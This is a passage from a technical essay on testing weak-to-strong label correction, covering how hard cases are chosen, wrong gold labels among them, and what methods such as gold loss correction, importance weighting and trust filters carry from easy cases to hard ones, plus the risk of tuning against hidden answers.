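Gains were largest in bins close to the training bin and shrank with distance. When the gap was wide enough, accuracy sometimes fell below that of the untrained model. On MMLU-Pro, for example, training the largest model on the easiest bin helped with nearby easy bins, but the benefit quickly disappeared in the harder half. Training on the hardest BBH questions also made models worse at easy ones. Results varied a lot by dataset. Accuracy on ARC barely changed in any bin, while on GSM8K the Qwen models improved moderately across bins and the Llama models mostly didn't.

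The ranking seems solid. When Kordi and colleagues recalculated it with a random quarter of the models, it hardly changed. Newer models that weren't used in the ranking also did worse on the harder bins. So largely the same cases are hard for different language models.

But they have much less in common with people. Kordi and colleagues compared their ranking with the human-based scores using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated. They also included two smaller datasets, GPQA-Extended (graduate-level science questions) and IFEval (tests of whether models follow instructions).

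| Score | Dataset | Correlation with Rasch difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Answer length | MATH | 0.56 |
| Reasoning steps | GSM8K | 0.49 |
| Question length | BBH | 0.42 |
| Reasoning steps | MATH | −0.08 |
| Answer length | MuSR | −0.13 |
| Answer length | IFEval | −0.14 |
| Answer length | GPQA-Extended | −0.17 |
| Answer length | MMLU-Pro | −0.28 |

Most of the other correlations, including those for school grades and expert ratings, were between −0.3 and 0.3. The 0.56 figure needs some caution, because a caption in the same paper describes the correlations for answer length as consistently negative. The MATH results also cover only the dataset's hardest level, and a narrow range of difficulty tends to weaken correlations.

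The hardest bin for models includes a third-grade question about what happens to a rolling ball when a force pushes it forward, while an eighth-grade question about dams is in the easiest bin. The hardest bin also includes a high school question about how many people a pollster must survey for a given margin of error. The standard formula gives 1,536.64, and the answer choices include both 1,536 and 1,537. Many models may have used the right formula and missed the question only because of how they rounded.

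### Why the two studies disagree

A wide gap in difficulty on a human scale can be a narrow one for a model. Suppose that school grade and Rasch difficulty both follow a bell curve and have a correlation of 0.2. The average Rasch difficulty of the hardest 30% of questions by grade is then less than half a standard deviation above that of the easiest 30%. If the questions are split by Rasch difficulty instead, the averages of the easiest and hardest tenths are 3.5 standard deviations apart, a gap more than seven times as large. Many of the "hard" questions in a split by school grade would therefore be easy for the model.

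This can't be the whole explanation, because Hase and colleagues also found high recovery when they split questions by the loss of the smaller models. According to Kordi and colleagues, *Easy2Hard-Bench* chose language models whose rankings best matched human judgments and still found that transfer worked best between similar difficulties. Both studies suggest that the size of the difficulty gap matters whichever score one uses. For example, recovery on college questions fell from 97% to 57% as the examples got easier.

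The baseline probably matters a lot in explaining why training sometimes did harm in one study but was still quite useful at the widest gap in the other. Hase and colleagues used a version of Llama-2 that hadn't been trained to follow instructions. It solved 4.8% of a mixed set of GSM8K problems without examples and 56.2% with eight worked examples. The examples more likely showed it how to set out a solution than taught it that much arithmetic, and easy problems can show this about as well as hard ones.

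Hase and colleagues tested this idea by prompting models with trivial questions in the right format, such as which food is usually yellow. Accuracy still depended on the difficulty of the examples, so learning the format isn't the only benefit. But they ran this check on MMLU and StrategyQA, not on GSM8K, where the gain looks most like an effect of format. Kordi and colleagues used models that had already learned to follow instructions, so any examples could help those models less and harm them more.

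The two studies also measured success differently. Kordi and colleagues have no result for training and testing in the same bin, because the training and test questions would have been identical. Without that result as the gold ceiling, we can't calculate the share recovered. If training on easy questions doesn't help with the hardest ones, the difficulty gap may be too wide, or training of this kind may not help with them at all. On ARC, where scores hardly changed, the share recovered would be roughly zero divided by zero.

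The training was also different. Kordi and colleagues adjusted all of a model's parameters over five passes through the data, which can damage a model that already works well. This happened with MATH, where training on the dataset's own solutions made every model significantly worse, so they replaced those solutions with correct ones that models had written. Some of the losses in their study may therefore come from the training rather than the difficulty gap, although that wouldn't explain why the losses grew as the gap widened.

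The width of the gap explains why transfer weakens, and the baseline and training method probably explain much of why it turned negative in only one study. The choice of score matters mainly because it changes the width. A better comparison would set aside half of each bin for testing, so that every bin had a ceiling, and run both kinds of score on the same model. Neither study tested label correction, so they show how knowledge transfers from easy to hard questions but not whether a method can find errors in weak labels.

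### Wrong gold labels among the hardest cases

A model can fail a question because the question is hard or because the answer key is wrong. If we pick the questions that models fail, we get both hard questions and mislabeled ones.

Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, measured how much this matters in ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. People had already relabelled its 50,000 validation images and found that 11.1% of the original labels were wrong. The label was wrong for 28% of the images that one common classifier got wrong, and for 61% of the 1,892 images that all 66 classifiers got wrong. Only 11% of those 1,892 images showed a single object and had a correct label, which is what someone building a hard test would want.

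The arithmetic is simple. Let π be the share of wrong labels in the whole dataset, f the share of cases selected as hard, and c the share of all wrongly labelled cases that end up in the selection. The share of wrong labels among the selected cases is then

θ = πc / f.

The images that all 66 classifiers missed make up only 3.8% of all images (f = 0.038) but include about 20% of the wrong labels (c ≈ 0.2), so the error rate among their labels, θ, is more than five times the overall rate, π. Since c can't exceed 1, θ can't exceed π / f. For example, if 3% of all gold labels are wrong and the test hides the hardest 30% of cases, at most 10% of the hidden labels are wrong. The share of hidden labels that are wrong rises as the selection gets stricter.

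Wrong labels also affect scores based on loss. Guo ranked the images by the average probability that the classifiers gave to the label and took the same number from the bottom. Of those, 58% had a wrong label. The Rasch model has the same weakness, because a question with a wrong key looks extremely hard. Kordi and colleagues tried a richer model that allows even the best test taker to fail some questions, but it placed questions that no model could answer in the middle of the difficulty scale. They therefore kept the Rasch model, which puts such questions at the top, along with any that have a wrong key.

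Tests for language models have similar problems. *From Small to Large* (2026) found 107 medical questions that all twelve of its models missed. In the three it reproduces, the models agree with one another but not with the answer key. One of these questions refers to a figure that isn't in the dataset. No independent clinician has reviewed the questions, so the models could still be wrong.

Experts have checked physics benchmarks more closely. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) examined 32 errors on CMT-Benchmark, a condensed matter physics test, and traced 30 to the benchmark and 2 to the model. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reviewed 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam and found that 16 had incorrect or physically impossible reference answers. Zhai and colleagues cite an estimate by the research organisation FutureHouse that about 30% of that exam's chemistry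 and biology answers are likely to be wrong.

Some datasets have fewer wrong labels. Kordi and colleagues found five among the roughly 130 questions in the hardest bin of GSM8K, and no sign of systematic mislabelling in the other datasets. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reviewed the statistics exam questions that at most one model got right and found two wrong answer keys. The other questions were hard, needed an image, or referred to another question. *KLEAR* (2026), a study of Korean-language tests, attributed 342 of 5,808 wrong responses (about 6%) to defective questions. That share is for wrong responses in general and would probably be higher among questions that every model misses.

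Wrong gold labels distort the score of a label correction. If a share g of the gold labels for yes/no questions is wrong, and those errors are unrelated to the correction's errors, any measured improvement is 1 − 2g times the true one. In the earlier example, the correction raised accuracy from 60% to 66.7%. With 10% of the gold labels wrong, the measured accuracies would be 58% and 63.3%, so a gain of 6.7 points would look like 5.3. A perfect correction would score 90%. If more than half of the gold labels in the hardest band were wrong, the better of two corrections would get the lower score.

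The strong model may also have learned the same misconception as the person who wrote the key, in which case its wrong answers will count as right. If the gold ceiling comes from training on faulty labels, it will be too low. In an experiment by Hase and colleagues, hard examples had twice the error rate of easy ones. The easy examples became the better training data for college questions once 10% of them were mislabeled.

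The remedy is to recheck the gold labels of the selected cases. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) sent the questions no model had solved back to the people who wrote them. Guo took 5,735 images that at least 50 of the 66 classifiers had missed and kept only the 444 where two independent relabellings agreed that the image showed its labelled class and nothing else. A separate group of models scored 22% on the full set and 44% on the checked images, which were still hard. But this filtering discarded more than nine in ten images, and keeping only the cases people agree on brings back the bias towards easy cases that the test is supposed to study.

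Guo tested whether two recent AI models could check the labels in ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because a classifier had misclassified them. A human annotator found wrong labels on 14 of 140 images, and the two models together found only one of the 14. The 10% error rate is no higher than ImageNet's, perhaps because the people who built ImageNet-A picked out clear images of single objects after the classifier had made its selection.

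### When the weak labeller's failures set the cut

Hiding exactly the cases that the weak labeller gets wrong determines the result in advance, even though those are the cases that need correction. In world B of the earlier example, the weak labeller made 350 errors on easy cases and 1,200 on hard ones. If the researcher hides those 1,550 cases, the labeller is always right on the trusted set and always wrong on the hidden set. A method that learns from the trusted set will treat every weak label as correct, change nothing and score 0%, while one that reverses every hidden label will score 100%. Neither score shows how well the method would do in practice.

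Adding some correctly labelled cases to the hidden set makes this problem less extreme but doesn't solve it. Suppose the researcher hides the 1,550 errors together with 1,450 correct labels. The error rate is then 52% on the hidden set and still zero on the trusted set, when the real rates were 40% and 5%. By selecting the cases this way, the researcher has set the error rates that the method is supposed to estimate.

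A loss-based score can have a milder form of the same problem. If small models give the right answer to a yes/no question an average probability below one half, they lean towards the wrong answer. If the question is hidden for this reason, a method that uses this information can do well by reversing the answer the small models would give. This matters most if the weak labeller is one of those small models.

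Using a different weak labeller to rank the cases helps only if the two make different mistakes. It also helps to know how random the mistakes are, because a labeller that failed a case by chance will often succeed on a second attempt, making the hidden set easier than it looked. Guo found little such randomness among image classifiers. When the classifiers were retested on eight new crops of each image they had all missed, they gave the original label only 0.7% of the time.

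Selecting cases by the strong model's failures creates a similar problem in a test of label correction, because it lowers that model's untrained score and leaves more room for an apparent gain. For example, *Benchmarks in Leipzig* had five models attempt each question and kept the question only if at most three were right. The models' average accuracy on the kept questions therefore can't be above 60% in those attempts, however good the models are.

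### Choosing a score

In a real application, the hard cases lack gold labels because people can't label them reliably or affordably, so the closest way to imitate them is to find the cases that people struggle to label. The researcher would recruit people like those who would supply the trusted labels, give them the same time and tools, and hide the gold labels for the cases on which they disagree, give up or take too long. Choosing cases this way doesn't use the gold labels, so the choice can't leak the hidden answers through them, and a wrong gold label can't make an easy case look hard. The gold labels must come from a better source, such as specialists with much more time, because a majority vote among the same people is least reliable on these cases.

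If a dataset already includes answers from many people, a Rasch model fitted to those answers is a good substitute. The model needs an answer key, so someone should check the questions it ranks as hardest. Without such answers, expert ratings and school grades are the next best choice. They are coarse, but they relate to who could label the case.

Asking a language model how hard people would find each question is not yet a good substitute for measuring it. The Decoder's *The curse of knowledge means smarter AI models aren't better at understanding* covers a study in which models' estimates had an average correlation below 0.5 with the difficulty people actually experienced. GPT-5 reached 0.34, less than the older GPT-4.1, and the 14 best models combined reached about 0.66.

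Different cases are hard for people and for models, so a hidden set chosen by human difficulty will contain many cases that are easy for the strong model. A correction could succeed on those by relying on the strong model's answers and fail on the rest. The researcher should choose the hidden cases by human difficulty, then use scores from models to report results separately for the cases that are easy for models and those that are hard for them.

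## What each correction method carries from easy cases to hard ones

Every correction method learns something from cases with reliable information and applies it to cases without. It might learn an error rate, a link between confidence and error, or a way of recognising correct answers. If what it learned doesn't hold on the hard cases, the correction can do harm there even if it works perfectly on the trusted set.

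### How a borrowed error rate reverses a correction

Take one hard case from the 10,000. The weak label is "no", but the strong model, before any training on weak labels, gives "yes" a probability of 0.8. If the weak labeller errs at rate e in both directions, Bayes' rule combines the two opinions:

P(yes | weak "no") = 0.8e / (0.8e + 0.2(1 − e)).

With the 5% error rate from the easy cases, the probability that the true answer is "yes" is 0.04 / 0.23, or 17%, so the correction keeps the "no". With world B's true error rate of 40% on hard cases, the probability is 0.32 / 0.44, or 73%, so the correction should change the label to "yes".

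When a label disagrees with a strong model that is 80% sure of its answer, Bayes' rule implies that the label is more likely to be right only if the labeller's error rate is below 20%. The label should therefore be kept if the labeller has a 5% error rate, but replaced with the model's answer if the error rate is 40%.

Suppose the strong model gives 1,000 hard cases the same 0.8 probability of "yes", and 800 of them really are yes. In world B, the weak labeller says "no" to 440 cases, and 320 of those labels are wrong. A method that assumes a 5% error rate leaves all 440 unchanged, while one that assumes 40% changes them all to "yes", which fixes the 320 errors but introduces 120 new ones. In world A, the weak labeller says "no" to 230 cases and is right about 190, so assuming a 40% error rate would fix 40 labels but make 190 correct ones wrong.

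The calculation also assumes that the strong model's 0.8 is accurate on hard cases and that its errors are unrelated to the weak labeller's. If only 60% of the hard cases it scores at 0.8 are really yes, the answer is exactly 50%, even with the correct error rate of 40%.

The main kinds of method differ in what they produce and in what has to stay the same:

| Method | Output | What must stay the same on hard cases |
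|---|---|---|
| Gold loss correction | A model trained with an adjusted loss | The error channel |
| Importance weighting | Weights for the trusted cases | The link between a case's features and its labels |
| Case-dependent channel | A probability for each label | The formula for the error rates, or the accuracy of the strong model's probabilities |
| Trust filter | A selection of weak labels | The signs of a correct answer inside the weak model |
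| Selective use of weak labels | A mix of weak labels and the strong model's own | The strong model's ability to tell what it knows |

### Gold loss correction

Gold loss correction (Hendrycks et al., 2018) carries over the error channel. It takes a trusted set and a larger set that has only weak labels. It represents the channel as a corruption matrix C, where C_ij is the probability that a case of true class i gets the weak label j.

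To estimate the matrix, the method first trains a classifier on the weak labels, so that the classifier predicts what the weak labeller would say. It then takes the set A_i of trusted cases with gold label i and averages the classifier's predictions over them:

Ĉ_ij = (1 / |A_i|) Σ p̂(weak label j | x), summed over the cases x in A_i.

Next, the method trains a new model on all the data, using the ordinary loss on trusted cases. On the others, it multiplies the model's probabilities s by the matrix, s̃ = Ĉᵀs, which turns a prediction of the true label into a prediction of the weak label, and computes the loss from that prediction. After training, the model's own probabilities, without the matrix, estimate the true labels.

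Suppose that 80% of a large group of similar hard cases are yes. In world B, 56% of their weak labels are yes. With the matrix from the easy cases, the model predicts that a true yes share of p will produce a weak yes share of 0.05 + 0.9p, so it fits the data with p = 57%, which is close to an even split even though the true share is 80%.

The error rate is still below 50%, though. If errors are also symmetric, most of the weak labels in a large group are correct, so assuming the wrong error rate mainly distorts the model's confidence. The earlier reversal happened because a single weak label was weighed against the strong model's prediction.

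Errors that are mostly in one direction can reverse the result for a whole group. Suppose four in five hard cases are truly yes. The labeller misses 60% of these, as a student who can't see faint fractures might, and wrongly reports 5% of the noes as yes. Only 33% of the weak labels are then yes. Correcting with the easy-case matrix lowers this to 31%, so the model learns "no" for the whole group.

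The good results from 2018 don't show how the method would perform if the trusted cases were all easy, because the random trusted sets included hard cases. With those sets, the estimate of the matrix was excellent. In one experiment with 100 classes of images, replacing it with the true matrix improved the error score by less than one percentage point. Adding more easy cases to an all-easy trusted set would make the estimate more precise, but the estimated rate would still be wrong for hard cases.

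Hendrycks and colleagues also tried labels from a weak classifier, which resemble a real weak labeller's labels more than artificially flipped ones do. On ten classes of images, where 40% of these labels were right, correction reduced the error from 28.3% to 26.9% when 1% of the cases had trusted labels, and from 25.9% to 19.2% when 10% did. These gains are much smaller than those with artificial flips. One reason is that training on the uncorrected labels already worked fairly well, probably because many of the errors cancelled out. The experiment drew each label at random from a flattened version of the classifier's probabilities, which made the errors less consistent and so more likely to cancel out.

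*From Theory to Decision Rule* (2026), a study of weak labels for medical images, gives a formula for this kind of averaging. If errors are independent from case to case, n_g gold labels and n_w weak labels are worth

n_eff = n_g + λn_w

gold labels, where λ is the share of a gold label's information that one weak label carries. For a balanced yes/no question with symmetric errors, λ is 1 + e log₂ e + (1 − e) log₂(1 − e), or about 0.71 at a 5% error rate and 0.03 at 40%. The 3,000 weak labels on the hard cases are therefore worth about 2,100 gold labels in world A and about 90 in world B. Even the second number is positive, and in this model extra weak labels never hurt in the long run. But if the labeller makes the same mistake on every case of some kind, additional labels just repeat it.

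Liu (2021), in *Understanding Instance-Level Label Noise*, proved that loss correction probably helps on cases that appear many times in the training data. On cases that appear only a few times, it has a real chance of doing worse than memorising the weak labels, even when it is given the correct error rates. If a case appears three times and two of its labels are wrong, a model that memorises them is right a third of the time, while a correction can amplify the majority and make the model confidently wrong. Rare cases aren't necessarily hard, but Liu notes that they may also have higher error rates because they are difficult to recognise.

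### Importance weighting

If the trusted set has too few hard cases, one can make each of them count for more. Importance weighting takes the trusted cases, compares them with the whole collection, and gives a trusted case with features x the weight

w(x) = p_all(x) / p_trusted(x).

The density ratio measures how much more common a type of case is in the whole collection than in the trusted set. One can weight the trusted cases by this ratio to train a model or to estimate how often the weak labeller errs. The method assumes that cases with the same features have the same chance of each label, and of each labelling error, whether or not they are in the trusted set.

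Suppose all 7,000 easy cases and a random 100 of the 3,000 hard cases have gold labels. Each gold-labeled hard case then stands for 30 hard cases, and each easy case stands for itself. If the weak labels are wrong on 40 of the 100, the estimate for all hard cases is 1,200 errors, with a standard error of about 150. With only five gold-labeled hard cases, each would stand for 600, so one more mistake among them would raise the estimate by 600. With none, the hard cases can't be weighted, because the density ratio requires division by zero.

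Giving more weight to the hardest of the easy cases doesn't solve this. Suppose the weak labeller's error rate rises from 2% on the easiest cases to 10% just below the cut point. A weighted average of these rates can't exceed 10%, so it can't reach the 40% in world B. That would require extending the upward trend past the cut point, which importance weighting doesn't do.

The software may give no warning, because a common way to estimate the ratio is to train a classifier to tell trusted cases from the rest, and its output will usually give a finite weight for every trusted case. One warning sign is that a few cases have most of the total weight, which is usually measured with the effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw². If 70 of the 7,000 trusted cases have a weight of 90 and the others a weight of 0.1, the whole set is equivalent to only about 86 equally weighted cases. But a large effective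 sample size doesn't rule out a problem, since 7,000 easy cases with equal weights have the largest possible one.

Other weighting methods put the weights on the weakly labelled cases. Hendrycks and colleagues compared their gold loss correction with a method by Ren and colleagues that uses a trusted set to learn how much each training case should count. On ten classes of images, the weighting method reduced the average error from 43% to 27%, while gold loss correction reduced it to 7%. On 100 classes, the weighting method had an error of 70%, compared with 54% without correction. If the trusted cases were easy, such a method would also be biased, because it could give a correctly labelled hard case little weight for not helping with easy ones.

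### Error channels that depend on the case

A method can estimate how the error rate changes from case to case instead of assuming one rate for all of them. The simplest way is to fit a formula on the trusted set. Suppose the weak labeller outputs a confidence score with each label, and on the easy cases it errs 2% of the time at 95% confidence and 8% of the time at 80% confidence. A logistic curve through these two points predicts an error rate of 38% at 60% confidence. If the labeller's confidence on the hard cases of world B is about 60%, the prediction is close to the true error rate of 40%, even though the curve was fitted without gold labels for any hard cases.

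But if the labeller doesn't notice that the cases are hard and stays 90% confident, the same curve predicts an error rate of 3%. The method assumes that confidence and error are related in the same way on both sides of the cut point. This is a weaker assumption than a constant error rate, but the trusted set can't confirm it either.

Another approach estimates the channel without gold labels. *Weakly Supervised Quantum Error Mitigation* (2026) traces it to Dawid and Skene's work on combining several annotators' answers. Their model treats the true labels as unknown and gives each annotator an error channel. The expectation-maximization (EM) algorithm guesses the true labels, uses the guess to estimate the channels, uses the channels to improve the guess, and repeats the last two steps. Later versions include a difficulty parameter for each item.

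Wen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, describe a version for a single weak labeller, which an AI agent devised. It takes the strong model, the cases and the weak labels, and works as follows:

1. The untrained strong model answers each two-way question several times, with different prompts and with the options in both orders. Each answer gives a margin, log P(A) − log P(B).
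2. The procedure describes each case by four features: the weak labeller's confidence, the average margin, how much the margins vary, and whether they agree with the weak label.
3. It models the error channel with two logistic functions of these features. One gives the chance that a true yes gets a weak yes, and the other the chance that a true no does. It chooses the coefficients that make the observed weak labels most probable.
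4. Bayes' rule combines this channel with the strong model's own probability, as in the reversal example. The procedure then softens the results for uncertain cases.
5. The strong model trains on these probabilities, and its new predictions help to estimate the channel and the probabilities again. This happens twice.

The output is a probability for each label and a strong model trained on those probabilities. It may seem odd that the procedure can estimate error rates without any gold labels. It does so from the disagreements between the two models. If the strong model gives a group of cases a probability π of yes, the share of weak yeses should be

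w = π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR,

where TPR and FPR are the two rates from step 3. With π = 0.8 and symmetric errors, w is 77% in world A and 56% in world B. The observed share therefore shows which world we are in. In world B the method would find the 40% error rate and correctly change the label in the reversal example.

All this depends on the strong model's probabilities. Suppose we are in world A, but the strong model is overconfident and assigns a probability of 0.8 to a group of cases when only 60% of them are yes. The weak labels are then 59% yes. The method attributes the whole difference between 80% and 59% to the weak labeller and estimates its error rate at 35%. It then calculates a 68% chance that a weak "no" should be a yes. The actual chance is 7%, so the method reverses labels that are nearly all correct. A second round may not fix this, because by then the strong model has trained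 on the bad probabilities.

The features and the strong model's probabilities also partly come from the same margins, so an error in the margins can affect both. When the method estimates that the weak labels are uninformative, it returns the strong model's prediction. According to Wen and colleagues, the procedure worked well on one set of chat preferences, but its gain on a production dataset was within the noise because the strong model's margins there were too weak to correct much.

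A trusted set could show whether the strong model's labels on easy cases are correct 80% of the time when it gives them a probability of 0.8. One could then adjust the model's probabilities before estimating the channel, but the adjustment would also have to work on hard cases.

### Trust filters

The filter in *Trust Functions* scores weak labels one at a time. Its inputs are a source dataset with gold labels, a target dataset without them, and a weak model that answers the questions in both. A small neural network learns from the source data to predict whether an answer is right, using the weak model's internal activations at the answer's last token (a word or piece of a word). The network then scores the weak model's answers on the target data, and the strong model trains on those with the highest scores.

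The network relies on right and wrong answers looking the same inside the weak model on hard cases as they did on the source data. It doesn't require an estimate of how often the weak model is right on hard cases.

The main mathematics experiment is close to a hidden-answer test, because its target is harder than its source. The filter learned from competition problems in MATH, then selected answers to olympiad-level problems in OMNI-MATH. The strong models trained on the selected answers and were tested on questions from AIME, a difficult American competition. Recovery was 89% to 92% in all four pairs of weak and strong models.

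Much of this improvement would have happened without the filter. In one pair, the strong model scored 10.9% before training, 19.6% after training on a random selection of weak labels, 22.0% with the filter and 22.9% with gold labels. In the other three pairs, the filter beat the random selection by less than one percentage point. The random selection was also quite good, because it took into account the model's performance at each difficulty level.

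The filter made a much bigger difference in another experiment, where a Llama model with 8 billion parameters trained on MATH answers from a small Gemma model. The Llama model started at 45.8%. Training on a random selection of weak labels lowered this to 43.0%, while training on filtered labels raised it to 51.1%, close to the 51.7% from gold labels. A filter can help more when unfiltered labels do harm, as they did here.

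The filter's purity was 69% on OMNI-MATH and 95% on MATH, but this difference can't be used to measure the effect of difficulty, because the weak labels came from different models, Qwen3-1.7B for OMNI-MATH and Gemma3-1B for MATH. The filter was also stricter on MATH, where it kept 500 of about 7,500 answers, or 7%, compared with 15% on OMNI-MATH. The source data for the MATH experiment is also unclear. The experiment's description names GSM8K as the dataset the filter learned on, but a table in the same paper lists MATH as the source and OMNI-MATH as the target.

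The filter fails when the format of the task changes. A filter trained on one set of multiple-choice questions ranked a right answer above a wrong one 92% of the time on other multiple-choice sets. One trained on chess puzzles did so only 56% of the time on multiple-choice questions, not much better than guessing. A hidden set that differs from the trusted set in both format and difficulty would therefore mix failures from both causes. Results also vary within a format. With the same weak model, the filter ranked the right answer higher almost 100% of the time on some science questions and 76% of the time on questions about social situations.

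### Whether a filter corrects hard cases or drops them

A filter can remove wrong labels but not correct them, and on hard problems it may remove nearly all the labels. *Trust Functions* breaks down the OMNI-MATH results for the smallest weak model by difficulty. The last column below combines the verdicts of an automatic checker and an AI judge.

| Difficulty | Problems | Answers kept | Kept answers that were right |
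|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 335 | 239 | 80% |
| 2 to 3 | 343 | 106 | 67% |
| 3 to 4 | 224 | 20 | 65% |
| 4 to 5 | 957 | 37 | 19% |
| 5 to 6 | 890 | 14 | 21% |

The filter kept 71% of the answers in the easiest group and less than 2% in the hardest. The two hardest groups contain two thirds of the problems but contributed only 51 of the 416 answers that the strong model trained on. About ten of those 51 were right. With two larger weak models, the filter kept 70 and 53 answers in the hardest group, and a little under half of them were right.

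This filter mostly drops hard cases, and only 21% of the hard answers it kept were correct. That could still be much better than chance if the small model solved very few of these problems, and dropping hard cases is sensible if nearly all of their labels are wrong. But the purity of 69% over all difficulties is misleading for a test of label correction, because it mostly reflects the easy problems.

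A strong model can still improve on hard problems after training mostly on easy ones, as it did on AIME. Shin, Cooper and Sala (2024) propose a mechanism for this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens*. Some cases contain an easy pattern that the weak model can use, some contain a hard pattern that only the strong model can use, and some contain both. The weak model uses the easy pattern to correctly label the cases that contain both. The strong model can then learn the hard pattern from those cases and apply it where the easy pattern is missing.

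For example, an image of a fracture might show both an obvious break and a subtle change in the bone around it. A student labels the image correctly because of the break, and a strong model learns from the label what the subtle change looks like. The model can then recognise the change in an image without an obvious break.

In this account, dropping the hard cases does little harm as long as enough overlapping cases remain. The strong model can learn the hard pattern only from those overlapping cases, however large the dataset is. If there are none, the filter may produce a very clean training set from which the model learns nothing about the hard cases. Shin and colleagues look for overlapping cases by separating out the cases on which the weak model has low confidence, then finding high-confidence cases that resemble them. This fails if the weak model is confident on hard cases, which would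 also cause errors in a channel based on confidence.

The preference for easy cases can itself help with training. *Trust Functions* measures this on chess by comparing the filter with a random selection of puzzles with the same mix of difficulty ratings. For a strong model with 1.7 billion parameters, an ordinary random selection gave a score of 22.1%, the matched selection 24.8% and the filter 25.4%, so most of the filter's benefit came from choosing easier puzzles. For a model with 14 billion parameters, the corresponding scores were 38.1%, 35.9% and 44.1%, so easier puzzles alone didn't help. The larger model must have gained from something else in the selection, such as more accurate labels. But the source and target puzzles came from the same collection, so this doesn't show that the filter could find accurate labels among puzzles harder than any it had learned from.

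Someone using a filter must also decide how many labels to keep. In the mathematics and general knowledge experiments, *Trust Functions* sets this number by using gold labels from the target data to count how many weak labels are right. The gold labels don't affect which answers rank highest, but a hidden-answer test would still have to forbid using them to set the number.

The paper also describes a way to choose a minimum trust score from a smaller sample of gold labels in the target domain. Suppose n labels in the sample score above some threshold, and a share r̂ of them is wrong. For a threshold fixed in advance, the true share of wrong labels is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no higher than

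U = r̂ + √(ln(1/δ) / (2n)).

The user then picks the lowest threshold at which U is below the error rate they will accept. On chess, with a sample of 3,000 puzzles, an error limit of 10% and δ = 0.1, this kept 16% of the weak labels, and their actual error rate stayed below the limit. However, trying many thresholds weakens the formal guarantee, and none of them qualified after a correction for this. Missing support is a more basic obstacle, because the bound holds only for cases like those in the sample, so a sample of easy cases gives no guarantee about hard ones.

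### Choosing between labellers when the data change

Several methods from 2025 choose which source to use for each label. Lang and colleagues' method uses the strong model's answer when that model's predicted chance of answering correctly is above 0.8. Otherwise, it uses the average of the weak label and the labels of similar questions.

The averaging leaves 90% of the weight on the original label, so a weak label that is certain of "no" can rise to at most a 10% chance of "yes", even if every similar question has the answer "yes". Because averaging can flip only uncertain labels, not confident errors, most of the correction comes from using the strong model's answers. In a test on science questions, the full method reached a PGR of 71%, which fell to 67% without the averaging and to 63% without the prediction of what the model knows.

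The method carries over the strong model's ability to predict which questions it will get wrong. As described earlier, this ability failed to transfer from science questions to school mathematics. In such a case, the strong model's answers would replace correct and incorrect weak labels alike, and the result would depend on which of the two models was more accurate.

When there are several weak labellers, a method can learn which of them to follow. Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, showed why this might be necessary. They trained a weak model on ordinary photographs, then trained a strong model on the weak model's labels for corrupted photographs. For 11 of 19 types of corruption, the strong model performed worse than the weak model.

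Their remedy combines the predictions of several weak models, which start with equal weights. The strong model first trains only on cases where all the weak models agree. Training then moves to all the cases and alternates between updating the strong model and updating the weights, giving more weight to weak models whose predictions fit the strong model's. On shifted data, this method did more than 30% better than the alternatives. The most accurate weak model usually ended up with the highest weight, even though the method had no gold labels.

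This method works on hard cases only if the strong model learns something from the cases where the weak models agree that helps it recognise the better labeller where they disagree. The weak models must also make different mistakes, because a hard case that they all get wrong in the same way will be included in the starting set.

A strong model can also do label refinement, writing new labels after seeing the weak ones as examples. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues, 2025) studies this in a mathematical model where the source data has gold labels and the target data has only weak ones. Each answer depends on a hidden "concept", such as the persona a chatbot adopts, and the frequency of these concepts differs between the source and target data. Under these assumptions, both refinement and direct training on weak labels leave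 an error that no amount of data removes.

They also show that the right answers can still be identifiable under two conditions. Different concepts must produce distinguishable patterns in the data, and the weak labels for each concept must change less between source and target than the concepts differ from one another, so that one can match the concepts across the two. One can then learn from the gold labels how each concept produces answers, estimate from the weak labels how common each concept is in the target data, and combine the two. Somerstep and colleagues tried a simple version of this in an experiment on teaching a model a persona. Direct training on weak labels made the model less accurate. Refinement preserved its accuracy but didn't fully teach the persona, while their procedure did both.

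But the proof assumes that the source and target contain the same distribution of questions, which isn't true when the gold labels cover only easy ones. It also assumes that each concept produces answers the same way in both. If a hard question depends on a concept that no easy question involves, the gold labels contain nothing to match it with.

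## Tuning against the hidden answers and transfer to new data

Most correction methods have settings that someone must choose, such as how many labels a filter keeps. If a researcher tries ten thresholds and keeps the one that scores best on the hidden set, the hidden labels have determined the threshold, even though the method was never given them. They have a similar influence when the researcher switches methods after a low score, or runs one method with several random seeds, which fix chance events such as the order of the training cases, and reports the best run.

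Nobody could make these choices on a real task whose hard cases have no gold labels. Tuning a method this way uses information that its users won't have, so its score will tend to be too high.

### The best of many tries

Suppose 20 corrections are all useless. Each changes 23% of the labels, as in the earlier example, but on average repairs as many as it damages. With 200 hidden cases, the measured change in accuracy has a standard error of 3.4 points, so some will appear to help and others to do harm. On average, the best of the 20 will appear to gain 6.4 points, almost as much as the real 6.7-point gain in the earlier example.

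| Useless corrections tried | Apparent gain of the best, 200 hidden cases | Apparent gain of the best, 3,000 hidden cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points | 0 points |
| 20 | 6.4 points | 1.6 points |
| 100 | 8.6 points | 2.2 points |
| 1,000 | 11.1 points | 2.9 points |

These figures assume that the corrections are independent of one another. Versions of a single method mostly change the same labels, so luck accounts for less of the best version's result.

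If the researcher fixes all the methods before seeing any scores, it is easy to allow for the number of tries. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, a paper on machine learning competitions, give the standard bound. With k methods and n hidden cases, the chance that any measured score is more than ε away from the true one is at most

2k e^(−2ε²n).

For 3,000 cases and 95% confidence, this gives a margin of 2.5 points for one method, 3.7 for 100 and 4.6 for 10,000.

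The bound no longer applies when researchers use earlier scores to choose each new method, as they usually do. In the worst case, the error then grows with the square root of the number of tries, so 100 times as many tries can produce ten times the error.

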